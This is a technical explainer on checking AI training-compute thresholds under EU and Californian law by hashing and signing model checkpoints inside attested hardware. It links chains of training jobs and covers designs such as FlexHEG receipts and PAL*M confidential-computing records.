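# Linking training jobs by hashing model checkpoints inside attested AI hardware

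## Why link a training job to the checkpoint it started from?

Some AI laws impose duties once a developer has used more than a set amount of computation to train a model. The threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) in the European Union and 10^26 in California. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Checkpoint linking is a proposed way to check these totals. Trusted hardware fingerprints the model whenever a training job loads or saves it and signs the fingerprint, which ties each job to the one before it. A regulator can then add up the computation across the whole chain of jobs.

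Suppose a rule limits the training of any one model to 10^26 FLOP, and the operator of a data centre declares four training jobs of 3×10^25 FLOP each. If the jobs produced four separate models, the operator has complied. But if each job after the first started from the weights the previous one saved, the result is one model trained with 1.2×10^26 FLOP, which exceeds the limit. The declared figures can be accurate in both cases, and counting chips and hours doesn't help, because the data centre did the same amount of work. The verifier (the regulator, treaty body or auditor that checks the operator's claims) needs to know where each job's starting weights came from.

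*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, describes this strategy, in which a developer reports one long run as many shorter ones, each supposedly "initialized" where the previous one ended. Shavit's remedy was to make every run start from random weights that the verifier can regenerate from a short seed. Linking jobs by checkpoint instead lets a job start from earlier weights, provided that the compute used to produce them counts toward the job's total.

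### Rules that already add compute up

On paper, splitting a training run gains the operator nothing under the EU AI Act or California's SB 53, because both laws count training compute cumulatively. Crossing either law's threshold brings extra duties, such as assessing and reporting severe risks. Neither law forbids training above its threshold, though a treaty could.

In the EU, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" when the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the Act as consolidated to 27 July 2026, still has that figure, but it may change. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. For the split run, the word "cumulative"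 matters more than the size of the threshold. Each of the four jobs above would already exceed 10^25 FLOP, so a developer using the same trick in the EU would run four jobs of 3×10^24 FLOP, for a total of 1.2×10^25.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the fullest account of what "cumulative" covers. Under Section 2.2, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, and any later development by the same provider, before or after release, is part of the same model. Annex A.1 addresses the split run almost directly. A provider that builds on existing weights, by merging or averaging models or by using old weights to initialise a new run, should include the compute that trained those weights. It should also count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data it discards.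 If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it should count the compute for all 100. It may leave out evaluations, failed experiments whose results it threw away, and the training of separate reward models. In distillation, where a new model learns from an older model's outputs instead of inheriting its weights, the provider may also leave out the compute that trained the older model.

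Annex A.2 gives a hardware-based formula for compute, C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the seconds of use, H is each chip's peak operations per second, and U is the average fraction of that peak actually used. With 10,000 chips at a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, a job of 3×10^25 FLOP lasts about 87 days. If the number of chips changes over time, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results. This is simple once someone has established which periods belong to the same model.

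The guidelines also allow a generous error margin of 30% of the reported estimate. A provider whose model took 1.2×10^25 FLOP could report 9.3×10^24, below the threshold, and still be within the margin if that was its best judgement. So a split that hides a 20% overshoot is barely distinguishable from permitted imprecision. Shavit's scheme likewise guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit, partly because model performance improves so slowly with added compute that missing a smaller violation may matter little. The main concern is a split that turns four jobs into ten or twenty.

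According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a different company that continues the training takes on a provider's obligations only if its modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. If four companies ran the four jobs in turn, the second would add as much compute as the original, the third half as much as all the earlier jobs combined, and the fourth exactly one-third as much, so the fourth would not take on those obligations. This assumes that "original" includes the earlier modifications, which is not obvious. A useful record would therefore have to show who ran each job as well as where the weights came from. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

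California's definition is shorter. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model (broadly trained and general-purpose) whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. The four jobs total 1.2×10^26 operations, so their final product is a frontier model. The statute also covers a developer that has started training and intends to use that much compute, so an operator that planned all four jobs as one run is covered from the first day. The definition lacks the European detail on merged weights and synthetic data, and is less clear about how to count compute when one developer continues training another's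 model.

Under both laws, the developer adds up its own training compute. The Commission can request information and evaluate models, but if a developer presents four connected jobs as unrelated, the Commission receives four consistent files and has no obvious reason to doubt them. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a publication of the EU's Joint Research Centre, treats verifying training runs, both declared and undeclared, as a separate challenge. Checkpoint linking addresses a narrow part of that challenge, undeclared connections between declared jobs.

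### What a checkpoint holds, and why training stops and resumes

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model in training. It contains the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Adam, a common training algorithm, also keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the recent adjustments computed from the training data and one of their squares, and uses them to set the size of the next step. These averages are the optimizer state, and Shavit notes that a checkpoint should include them when the algorithm uses them. A checkpoint also holds a few small items, such as the step count and the current place in the training data. For a model with a billion weights, at four bytes per number, the weights take up 4 gigabytes and the averages take up 8. Checkpoints of the largest models can be terabytes each.

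An operator can discard the optimizer's averages and restart from the weights alone. Training is likely to be a little unstable while the optimizer builds new averages, but the model keeps nearly everything it has learned. So the absence of optimizer state isn't evidence that a job started from scratch.

Stopping and resuming is ordinary practice. Over months of work on thousands of chips some hardware will fail, and without a recent checkpoint each failure could cost the developer weeks of progress. Developers also stop a run to change the mix of training data, to go back to a point before something went wrong, or to free the chips for other work. Fine-tuning starts from a finished checkpoint by definition. An honest large run is therefore usually a string of jobs too, with the same gaps and reloads as a dishonest one, and a verifier can't treat a reload as suspicious in itself. (Nor would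 a ban on reloads be practical.)

### Hashes, chains, trees and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into 64 hexadecimal digits beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 digits beginning 185f8db3. A terabyte checkpoint also produces a 64-digit hash. The same input always gives the same output, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two different inputs that give the same output. A verifier can therefore store a model's hash without seeing the model, which is important to companies that regard their weights as their main trade secret. If the operator later produces a file with the same hash, the verifier can conclude that it is the original checkpoint.

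Comparing hashes only shows whether two checkpoints are identical, though. The hashes of "hello" and "Hello" are no more alike than those of two unrelated texts. Likewise, if the last digit of one weight out of a billion changes, the old and new hashes won't show that the two checkpoints are nearly identical.

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. In a three-line logbook, for example, line two ends with the hash of line one, and line three ends with the hash of line two. Anyone who alters line one must also alter line two to match, and then line three. A verifier who has kept only the hash of line three can detect the change. Checkpoint linking applies this idea to training. The second job's lineage record, a signed entry describing that job, includes the hash of the checkpoint that the first job saved. The chain protects only links that have been recorded,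 so an operator free to write its own records could leave the hash out and call the second job a new model.

No single chip holds all the weights of a large model. Each holds a piece, called a shard. A Merkle tree combines the shards' hashes into one. With four shards A, B, C and D, the operator's machines hash each shard, then hash A's and B's hashes together, then C's and D's, and then hash those two results into a single value, the Merkle root. The root commits the operator to all four shards. To check shard C against the root, a verifier needs only C itself, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. Even with 1,024 shards, a verifier needs only ten hashes besides the shard being checked.

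A digital signature ties a statement to the holder of a key. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public one. If a device signs the statement "this job used 3×10^25 FLOP" and somebody later changes the 3 to a 1, the signature no longer matches, and anyone with the public key can detect the change. But a valid signature doesn't show that the statement is true. If the operator holds the private key, they can sign a false record, and the signature only makes it hard for them to deny later that they signed it. For the record to be stronger evidence, the key must be kept where the operator can't reach it, and only software that the verifier has approved must be able to use it.

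### Attestation and the trusted boundary

Attestation is the usual way to establish both. The manufacturer builds a private key into a chip and vouches for the matching public key. When the chip starts, it hashes the firmware and software it loads. On request, it signs those hashes together with a fresh random number from the verifier, so the operator can't pass off an old answer as a new one. If the verifier has approved a training program whose hash begins 7f3a, a valid attestation containing that hash shows that a chip holding a genuine key is running that program.

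Attestation is strong evidence of what software a chip is running, but it doesn't show that the software works correctly. If the approved code hashes the weights it loads but has a bug that skips the optimizer state, the attestation will still be valid. Attestation also doesn't cover other machines, so a chip can attest to its own software while the rack beside it trains something else. The evidence is weaker when the chip's owner is willing to take the hardware apart. Shavit reports that hardware security researchers generally believe an attacker with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its attestation. He still saw a use for attestation, because most such attacks damage the chip in ways that a later inspection could find.

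Because of these limits, we need to define the trusted boundary, the set of hardware and software whose behaviour the verifier relies on. It includes the attested processors, their firmware, the memory they protect, and the code that hashes the weights and signs the records. It excludes the disks, the network, the scheduler that starts and stops jobs, the host computer's ordinary operating system and the operator's staff.

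In Shavit's design, for example, a chip copies its shard of the weights at random moments to storage that the operator controls, because the copies are too large to keep anywhere else. The chip either stores the copy's hash in memory that only its firmware can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. If the operator alters the copy, it will no longer match the hash. The hash can't stop the operator from deleting the copy, but the verifier would then have a hash with no matching file, which is a reason to ask questions.

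### An operator that cheats only if nobody will notice

The protection needed depends on the opponent, assumed here to be an operator who controls the host computers and all the storage. The operator can run any software outside the trusted boundary and can copy, swap, withhold or delay any file that crosses that boundary. It may also have plenty of money and time. Shavit allows for an operator willing to use more compute to fake its records than the original training run took, and he wants a system that can withstand government hackers.

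This operator's wish to look innocent limits what it can do. Shavit borrows the term "covert adversary" from cryptography for a party that may profit from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. This makes the verifier's task much easier, because the system only has to ensure that a split run leaves a visible trace, rather than prevent it. The trace could be a missing record, a hash that matches nothing, or a checkpoint with no known origin. Refusing to cooperate wouldn't protect the operator either, since Shavit would treat refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

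He considers two kinds of operator: companies supervised by their own government, and states that have made an agreement with one another. The assumption fits companies better. A company that a regulator catches faces fines and perhaps prosecution, and it can't easily move a data centre out of the jurisdiction. A state can withdraw from a treaty, or decide that a finished model is worth the scandal. In either case, a record of what it trained is useful only as a warning to the other states.

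## What is recorded at load and save, and how is compute added up?

Suppose job A saves a checkpoint, and job B later loads it and trains it for another 3×10^25 FLOP. For a verifier to link the two jobs months later, the trusted hardware must do five things.

1. The chips start the training software and attest to it. The hash of that software is the code measurement.
2. The software copies A's checkpoint from the operator's disks into protected memory and hashes the bytes as they arrive.
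3. Training runs while a meter counts the operations.
4. At the save, the software hashes the new weights and optimizer state while they are still in protected memory. Only then does it write them to disk.
5. A protected key signs one record that ties all of this together.

The timing of the hashes matters because the operator controls the disks. If the software hashed the file on disk and then read it again for training, the operator could swap the file between the two reads, and the record would contain the hash of a checkpoint that the job never used. Similarly, if the software hashed the output after it had left protected memory, the operator could swap the output first, and the record would contain the hash of a checkpoint that the job never produced.

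In symbols, the contents of the record for one job are

R = (p, w, o, m, f, t, d, s)

and the verifier receives R together with Sign(k, R), where k is the protected private key. The fields are:

- p, the parent hashes: one pair (weights, optimizer state) for each checkpoint the job loaded, or nothing if it started from scratch
- w and o, the hashes of the weights and of the optimizer state that the job saved
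- m, the code measurement
- f, the metered FLOP
- t, the chip-seconds, which is the number of chips times the seconds they ran
- d, the identities of the chips
- s, a sequence number that goes up by one with each record, so that a missing record leaves a gap

For job B, p = {(w_A, o_A)} and f = 3×10^25. If the job ran on 10,000 chips for 87 days, as in the earlier example, t would be 7.5×10^10 chip-seconds. If the model were split across that many chips, each hash would be a Merkle root over the shards. One device could sign for the others, but only after checking their attestations.

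The formula is a composite for explanation, but most of its parts come from published designs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, proposes "workload certificates", in which chips sign a statement that a model came from specific code and data. The running count of FLOP, the hashing of data that arrives from outside, and the signed certificate for data that leaves come from *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). Shavit's earlier design had chips hash their shards of the weights and sign the result. To help with explanation, this report adds one record per job, the separation of the weights from the optimizer state, and record numbers.

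The second step works only if the software treats the right bytes as a checkpoint. Baker and colleagues count disguised weights and data among the difficulties of workload certificates. They also describe an attack in which an operator submits "training" code that simply overwrites the model with finished values hidden in the dataset. In a lineage record, such a job would have an empty p, as if it had started from scratch. Their suggested defence is to check that the code has the structure of gradient descent, the usual method of training:

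W_(i+1) = W_i + u(g_1, …, g_i)

Here W_i is the set of weights after step i, g_i is the gradient (the direction of adjustment computed from a batch of data), and u is a simple function. The data can then change the weights only through the gradients. So the code measurement is of little use until somebody has examined the measured code.

### Why the weights and the optimizer state need separate hashes

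If the record instead had a single hash over the whole checkpoint, the operator could delete Adam's two averages and start job B from the weights alone. The hash of what B loads would match nothing in A's record, so B would appear to have an unknown parent, even though it keeps most of the benefit of A's training.

If the weights and optimizer state are hashed separately, a job that loads only the weights still matches on the weights hash, and only its optimizer field is empty. The verifier should therefore link two jobs whenever their weights match, regardless of the optimizer state. A single combined hash would also break many links between honest jobs, because developers usually release weights without the optimizer state and fine-tuning commonly starts with a new optimizer.

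The optimizer hash still has some use. If both hashes match, B resumed exactly where A stopped. If the optimizer state matches but the weights don't, somebody probably changed the weights between the jobs and left the optimizer's averages alone. This would catch only a careless operator, since changing one number in the averages is just as easy and would break the match. A job could also load A's averages alongside random weights, but it would gain very little, because the averages mostly reflect A's most recent steps. When only the optimizer state matches, it is better to ask the operator why than to add A's compute.

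### From records to a total

Once the verifier has the records, the arithmetic is short.

1. Check every signature and code measurement, and look for gaps in the sequence numbers.
2. Build a table that lists each output hash w beside the job that produced it.
3. Look up every parent hash in the table. For each match, draw an arrow from the earlier job to the later one. A parent hash with no match is an unlinked checkpoint, and its compute is unknown, which is different from zero.
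4. To find the total for a model, start at the job that saved it and follow the arrows backwards, marking each job on the first visit. Add up f for the marked jobs.

As a formula, T(x) = Σ f(j), where j runs over job x and all of its distinct ancestors.

The word "distinct" matters as soon as a job has two parents. Suppose job A uses 4×10^25 FLOP. Jobs B (3×10^25) and C (2×10^25) both start from A's checkpoint. Job D then merges the results of B and C, for example by averaging their weights, and trains the merged model for another 1×10^25. The tempting shortcut is for each job to add its own compute to the totals of its parents. In units of 10^25 FLOP:

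| Job | Parents | Own compute | Adding the parents' totals | Counting each ancestor once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | A | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| C | A | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| D | B and C | 1 | 14 | 10 |

The correct total for D is 10×10^25, which equals California's threshold but does not exceed it. The shortcut gives 14×10^25, 40% over the threshold, because it counts A's compute twice, once through B and once through C. Repeated merges inflate the total even more. If a developer splits a model into two branches and merges them again ten times in a row, the shortcut counts the first job 1,024 times. Following only the parent with the larger total undercounts instead, giving 8×10^25 for D because it leaves out C's compute.

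So a running total isn't enough, because the verifier can't tell from B's 7 and C's 6 that they have 4 in common. The verifier needs either all the earlier records or, for each checkpoint, a list of its ancestors and how much compute each one used.

Two records can have the same output hash if a job loads a checkpoint and saves it unchanged, or if the operator repeats a job so exactly that the output is identical to the last bit. The cautious choice is to follow both records, though this would count both runs of a repeated job against an honest operator. For a model released before any lineage records existed, the verifier could enter the hash by hand, with a published or agreed estimate of the model's compute.

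The merge should happen inside the trusted boundary. Averaging two sets of weights takes almost no computation, so an operator could do it on an ordinary computer, but the result would then reach job D as an unlinked checkpoint.

The same graph supplies the figures for the European Commission's one-third test. Job B adds 75% to A's compute and C adds 50%, so a different company running either one would take on a provider's obligations. D adds 1 to an inherited 9, or about 11%, so its operator would not. The field d identifies only the chips that ran the job, so if a cloud company owns them, the customer's name has to come from another source.

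### FlexHEG receipts

Checkpoint linking keeps one record per job. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system with much more detailed records, called FlexHEG. It would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that monitors what enters and leaves. The guarantee processors would issue "receipts", signed descriptions of what data a chip processed and how. A receipt could accompany any intermediate result, such as a gradient or a shard of the weights, when one chip passes it to another.

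The processors can also combine receipts. If three devices contributed X, Y and Z FLOP to a result K, a higher-level receipt can record that K took X+Y+Z FLOP, or only that it took less than some limit L. Following the receipts back to the random starting weights gives the total compute for a finished model. Receipts can also contain hashes of the training data, so that a developer can later prove to an auditor which data it used.

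This is attractive for companies that don't want to disclose how they train. In the example above, the operator could give the verifier a single statement, that D's model took no more than 10^26 FLOP, and keep the four jobs and their sizes private. But the verifier could then no longer redo the sum and would have to rely on the guarantee processors to have counted A only once. The simplification also works only for claims that a processor can derive mechanically from the receipts, which include a compute total but generally not "this model is safe". Where this automatic method fails, Petrie and colleagues suggest that a representative of the verifier could read the detailed receipts in a controlled room and leave with only what they remember.

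Receipts cover only training done on FlexHEG devices. If unencrypted weights leave those devices, a developer can fine-tune them or merge them with other weights on ordinary machines. Petrie and colleagues think it somewhat unlikely that this would improve a model more than a tenfold increase in compute would, and they recommend setting thresholds conservatively to allow for it. A tenfold allowance is large, because the European and Californian thresholds are only a factor of ten apart.

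They also raise a harder case, in which a developer trains several networks separately and then routes each user's input to one or more of them. Four networks trained with 3×10^25 FLOP each would count as four models. No weights pass between them, so neither receipts nor parent hashes would connect them. Smaller separate networks should perform worse than one large one, which limits what a developer gains by splitting up the training. A regulator could also ask for basic information about each training run and look for many similar runs happening at the same time.

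### Counting FLOP across many accelerators

Petrie and Aarne explain in more detail how to count compute for a cluster of accelerators (GPUs and similar chips). Their design places a component called an Interlock on the only path by which data and instructions enter or leave an accelerator. Each Interlock keeps a log with one line for every accelerator whose work could have affected the data it now holds. The procedure has four steps.

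1. The operator switches every accelerator off for long enough to erase its memory, then switches it on again.
2. Each Interlock creates a new session ID and sets the FLOP count for that session to zero.
3. Whenever an accelerator sends data to another, the Interlock attaches its entire log to the front.
4. The receiving Interlock adds any sources it doesn't already have. For sources it does have, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

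Each source has its own line to prevent the double counting that affected job D. Suppose one accelerator does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, the first accelerator would add the 3,000 it receives to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. With separate lines, it records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for the other, which add up to the correct 3,000. If two counts for the same session differ, keeping the higher one is safe because a session's count never goes down, so the higher count includes the lower one.

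Likewise, in the example, B's log would contain A: 4 and B: 3, and C's would contain A: 4 and C: 2. Merging the two logs gives A: 4, B: 3, C: 2, and adding D's own 1 brings the total to 10.

A session ID takes 16 bytes and a count takes 12, so a log covering a million accelerators comes to roughly 30 megabytes, which is small next to the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. If the logs became a burden, some nodes could summarise groups of sources. When an accelerator streams its output while still computing, the log leaves before the data, so work done during the transmission could influence the data without appearing in the count. Petrie and Aarne would add an allowance to the log in advance and stop the stream if the accelerator exceeded it. The resulting error stays fixed, because the other Interlocks keep the highest count and don't add the allowances together.

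The method counts all the work that *could* have influenced a result, which is generally more than the work that did. If an accelerator spends the morning on one model and the afternoon on another without restarting in between, the morning's work counts toward the second model too, so operators have a reason to restart between unrelated jobs. The method can also undercount in one case. Work that never leads to a message, such as a failed attempt to generate synthetic reasoning, may not appear in any other accelerator's log. The Commission's guidelines count rejected synthetic samples, but the FlexHEG total would omit an accelerator that produced only such samples and sent nothing.

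The main way to cheat is to bring in data from outside the cluster, since the results of earlier training could be labelled as ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne offer two remedies. In the first, the Interlock logs the hash and amount of the incoming data, and an auditor later confirms having inspected data with that hash. In the second, data can enter only after a delay, with an auditor or an entry in a public blockchain showing that its hash already existed some time ago. This makes it slow to feed one run into the next. Small amounts could enter without either check, as long as the log keeps a running total so they can't build up unnoticed.

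They apply the delay to the kind of split run that checkpoint linking is meant to catch. If the hardware stops every run at 10^26 FLOP and outside data has to be three months old, a developer who wants 10^27 FLOP needs ten runs in sequence, which they estimate would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. (Ten runs have only nine gaps, so the waiting alone would take 27 months.) Even a few seconds of delay might hinder someone trying to combine separate clusters in parallel, because parallel training requires constant communication.

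A three-month wait would seriously inconvenience an honest developer whose run crashed, and a parent hash can help avoid it. When data leaves the cluster, it can carry a signed certificate with the full log. If a checkpoint later returns and its hash matches such a certificate, the new session could take over the old log, and the developer could resume the same day with the earlier compute still counted. The lineage record does this for whole jobs and requires hashing only at load and save, whereas FlexHEG attaches a log to every message.

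### Metered FLOP and chip-time

Both schemes need a trustworthy value for f, and nobody has a finished meter. Petrie and Aarne assume the Interlock can keep an accurate count, perhaps from performance counters, the programs sent to the chip, or power use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", the second-lowest of four readiness levels. Nvidia's H100 GPU already has operation counters, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against an adversary because they are accessible through firmware interfaces and Nvidia designed them for debugging.

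The chip-seconds in the record provide a check that doesn't depend on the meter. No job can do more operations than its chips could do at full speed, so f ≤ t × peak. For 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, running for 30 days:

10,000 × 10^15 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2.6×10^25 FLOP

If the record for such a job gives f as 3×10^25, the meter is wrong or the list of chips is incomplete. The peak must be the chip's peak rate in the fastest number format it supports. Petrie and Aarne put an H100's peak at 1.98×10^15 operations per second for 8-bit integers, about twice its rate for the 16-bit numbers common in training. California also counts integer operations.

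However, an operator facing a compute limit would rather under-report compute than over-report it, and a ceiling doesn't guard against under-reporting. For the same job, a figure of 1×10^25 implies an ordinary utilisation of 39%, while 2×10^24 implies about 8%, which might mean that the job was badly organised or that the meter missed most of the work. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the workload, hardware and software, so a low figure alone is weak evidence of under-reporting.

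A strict verifier could ignore the meter and count every job at its ceiling, the most compute its chips could have done in the time they ran. This is simple and hard to cheat if the chip-time is correct. But an operator working at 40% utilisation would have its compute counted at 2.5 times what it used, so under a limit of 10^26 operations it could use only 4×10^25. That might be acceptable as a penalty for a broken meter, but as the normal rule it would mostly punish operators for inefficiency.

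The record should specify whether f contains model FLOP or hardware FLOP, and a sum shouldn't mix the two. During training, a chip often discards intermediate results to save memory and computes them again later, which uses chip time but doesn't improve the model. As Baker and colleagues define the terms, model FLOP count each operation once and hardware FLOP include the repeats. The backward pass of a training step takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so repeating the whole forward pass adds about a third to the total. A job with 3×10^25 model FLOP could then show 4×10^25 on an accurate hardware meter.

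### Abandoned branches and work that never happened

Developers throw away a lot of training, and a model's total doesn't include it. Suppose a fifth job, E, also starts from A, uses 2×10^25 FLOP and turns out badly. No later job loads E's checkpoint, so E isn't an ancestor of D, and the total for D's model stays at 10×10^25 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines also exclude failed experiments.

A partial failure is harder to account for. Suppose A saved a checkpoint after every 1×10^25 FLOP, something went wrong near the end, and B resumed from the third checkpoint. B then inherits 3×10^25 FLOP from A, and the last quarter of A's work is an abandoned branch. The verifier can calculate this only if the hardware records the checkpoint's hash and the compute used so far at every save. If A's record contained only its final hash, the third checkpoint would match no record, and B would appear to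 have an unknown parent.

E doesn't count towards the model's total, but its record still matters because E used some of the data centre's compute. In what Baker and colleagues call "compute accounting", the verifier calculates a data centre's total compute use and checks whether the declared jobs account for nearly all of it. In the example, the model's total is 10×10^25 FLOP and the data centre's is 12×10^25 FLOP. If the operator withheld E's record, 2×10^25 FLOP would be unexplained, and the verifier couldn't tell a failed experiment from secret training. Petrie and colleagues would use receipts in the same way to support a negative claim, such as that no model trained in a data centre exceeded a given limit.

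One version of compute accounting in Baker and colleagues uses chip-hours:

chip-hours accounted for = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × assumed utilisation)

The 10,000 chips above ran for 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. At a true utilisation of 40%, an honest operator would declare 1.04×10^25 model FLOP. If the verifier assumes 50%, which Baker and colleagues describe as already common in training, the declared work accounts for only 5.76 million chip-hours. The remaining 1.44 million, a fifth of the total, would be enough to hide 2.6×10^24 FLOP at the assumed rate, even though this operator has hidden nothing. Baker and colleagues recognise that false alarms are a problem, and suggest basing the assumption on what operators can achieve in practice, or even helping slower operators to reach it. Assuming 40% would clear this operator, but it would also let an operator that had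 secretly reached 50% hide some of its work.

An operator trying to keep one model under a compute limit has a reason to under-report the jobs in that model's chain, but the data centre's total must also add up. If B used 3×10^25 and its record shows only 1×10^25, the data centre's account is short by 2×10^25. The operator then has to invent work to cover the difference and attribute it to another model.

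Baker and colleagues describe three ways an operator could declare more computation than it performed. It could run a job once and declare it twice. It could submit code padded with unused calculations and skip them. Or it could declare that it had run a model on many inputs when it had predicted the outputs by a method that uses less compute. They propose searching for duplicate or near-duplicate declarations, inspecting the code for padding, and requiring intermediate results that the verifier can reproduce. They expect padding to be the hardest to detect.

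Lineage records help most with the first method. Declaring the same job twice requires a second hardware signature, with its own sequence number and chip-time, which the operator can't produce without running the chips or breaking into them. Hashes alone would help less, because changing a single weight gives a copied job's output a different hash and makes it look new. Padding remains a threat if somebody calculates f from the submitted code, because the result would include operations that the chips skipped. A meter that counts executed operations would leave them out.

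## Can confidential-computing GPUs produce these records today?

Existing hardware can produce part of a lineage record. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield et al., 2026) describes a system that uses one GPU and a confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the processor protects from the host computer. The system signs a statement identifying a fine-tuning job's starting and final models. The statement omits the optimizer state and the amount of compute used, and the paper leaves training on many machines to future work.

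### Who measures what

With Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), the processor encrypts a confidential VM's memory with keys that the host's software can't read. The operator's host still starts the VM and chooses its disk image, so the TDX module, a small trusted program that manages these VMs, hashes the image at launch. A confidential GPU extends the protected environment by encrypting its exchanges with the VM and attesting to its own firmware and settings, including whether its confidential mode is on.

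Neither measurement covers the model's weights. The launch hash covers the software present when the VM starts, and the job loads the weights later. The GPU's attestation would be the same whether or not its memory held a model. Software inside the VM therefore has to hash the weights.

To get a lineage record signed, software in the VM can put the record's hash in REPORTDATA, a 64-byte field in each TDX report that it can fill as it likes. The whole record wouldn't fit, but the operator could send it alongside the report for the verifier to hash and compare. The processor adds the launch hash and a keyed checksum to the report. The quoting enclave, a small Intel program isolated from the host, then verifies the checksum and signs the report. The signed report is called a quote.

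The hardware signs those 64 bytes without checking them, so a VM running the operator's own script could get a valid quote for the hash of any file. The verifier could detect this only by seeing that the launch hash doesn't match an approved image.

The approved image must also prevent the operator from tampering with the VM. Confidential computing usually protects a customer who controls the VM from a cloud company that controls the host, but with checkpoint linking, the operator may control both. If the image allowed remote logins or ran unapproved code after launch, the operator could write false records even though the launch hash was correct.

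### Binding the GPU to the VM

A valid quote from a VM and a valid attestation from a GPU don't show that the two worked together. The operator could collect an attestation from a genuine GPU in one rack and run the job on an altered GPU in another. To prevent this, the VM and the GPU set up shared keys using a standard protocol called SPDM. In outline:

1. The VM and the GPU each create a temporary secret and send the other a public value derived from it.
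2. Each combines its own secret with the other's public value, and both arrive at the same key. The host relays the messages but can't compute the key.
3. The GPU signs the exchange with the private key that Nvidia built into it, so the host can't substitute its own values.
4. The VM requests the GPU's attestation and checks the firmware and settings before sending it any work.
5. From then on, the two use the shared keys to protect their commands and data.

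If the host later redirects the VM's traffic to a different GPU, that GPU won't have the keys and the connection will fail. In PAL\*M, the evidence for the verifier includes the GPU's attestation token, and the VM's quote also covers the session setup. If the operator assigned an ordinary GPU to the VM, the token would be missing and the verifier would notice.

### How PAL\*M signs a job

Chantasantitam and colleagues built their prototype with Intel TDX and one Nvidia H100 with 94 gigabytes of memory. A job has five stages.

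1. Somebody requests an operation, such as fine-tuning, and supplies the inputs and a challenge that shows when the request was made. The host saves all of this to disk.
2. The VM copies the model and settings into protected memory and hashes them there.
3. The VM and the GPU run the job. The VM hashes the training data as it reads it.
4. The VM hashes the resulting model before it leaves protected memory.
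5. The VM puts the operation, the challenge and the hashes into the report, and the quoting enclave signs it.

Because the verifier doesn't have to be online during the job, Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend basing the challenge on a timestamp instead of a random number from the verifier, as in ordinary attestation. Months later, the verifier can check the signature, the challenge, the VM image, the GPU token and finally the hashes.

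The training data needs a different kind of hash because it is often too large for protected memory. The VM reads it from the operator's disk one record at a time, usually in random order. If the VM hashed the whole file at the start, the operator could change a record before the VM read it again for training. If the VM instead chained the hashes of the records as they arrived, each shuffle would produce a different result, which the verifier couldn't compare with a known hash of the dataset.

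PAL\*M uses a multiset hash, which gives the same result in any order:

MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b)

Here M is the collection of records, h turns a record b into a number, and M_b is how many times b appears. The VM multiplies the numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a 2,048-bit prime. For example, if the prime were 101 and three records had the values 7, 12 and 5, their product would be 420 and the remainder would be 16, regardless of the order of the records. The VM also attaches each record's index to the record before hashing, so the operator can't supply record 9 when the VM requests record 2.

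The method assumes that the job reads every record exactly once. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree for jobs that use only part of a dataset. The main benefit for a compute limit is that an auditor can later confirm which data the job read and check it for model weights disguised as training data.

### A parent link for fine-tuning, but not for training

PAL\*M has a separate list of measurements for each type of operation. For fine-tuning, quantization (storing weights with fewer bits) and pruning (removing some of them), the list is

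h(M_opt), h(M), h(M_tok), h(T), h(id_opt)

The list contains the hashes of the resulting model, the starting model, the tokenizer (which splits text into units), the settings and the type of operation. It can also include the GPU token and the hashes of the dataset and of an adapter (a small set of extra weights added to a model).

The hash h(M) is a parent link because a verifier can match it to the resulting model's hash in an earlier quote. Quantization changes the stored weights and therefore the hash, but a quantization quote contains the hashes from before and after, so a verifier can still link the two models. Chantasantitam and colleagues mention that verifiers can combine quotes this way, though the researchers use this to trace a model from data preparation to deployment, not to add up compute.

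The list for training jobs covers the architecture, dataset, settings, tokenizer and resulting model, but not a starting model. That is enough for a model trained from scratch, but in a split run every job after the first starts from a checkpoint. If the operator declared those jobs as training, their quotes would have no field for the parent, and the verifier would see no connection between the four models. The missing field would be evidence of a fresh start only if the approved code could not load existing weights. A simple remedy would be to use the fine-tuning list for every job, with a special entry for a start from random weights.

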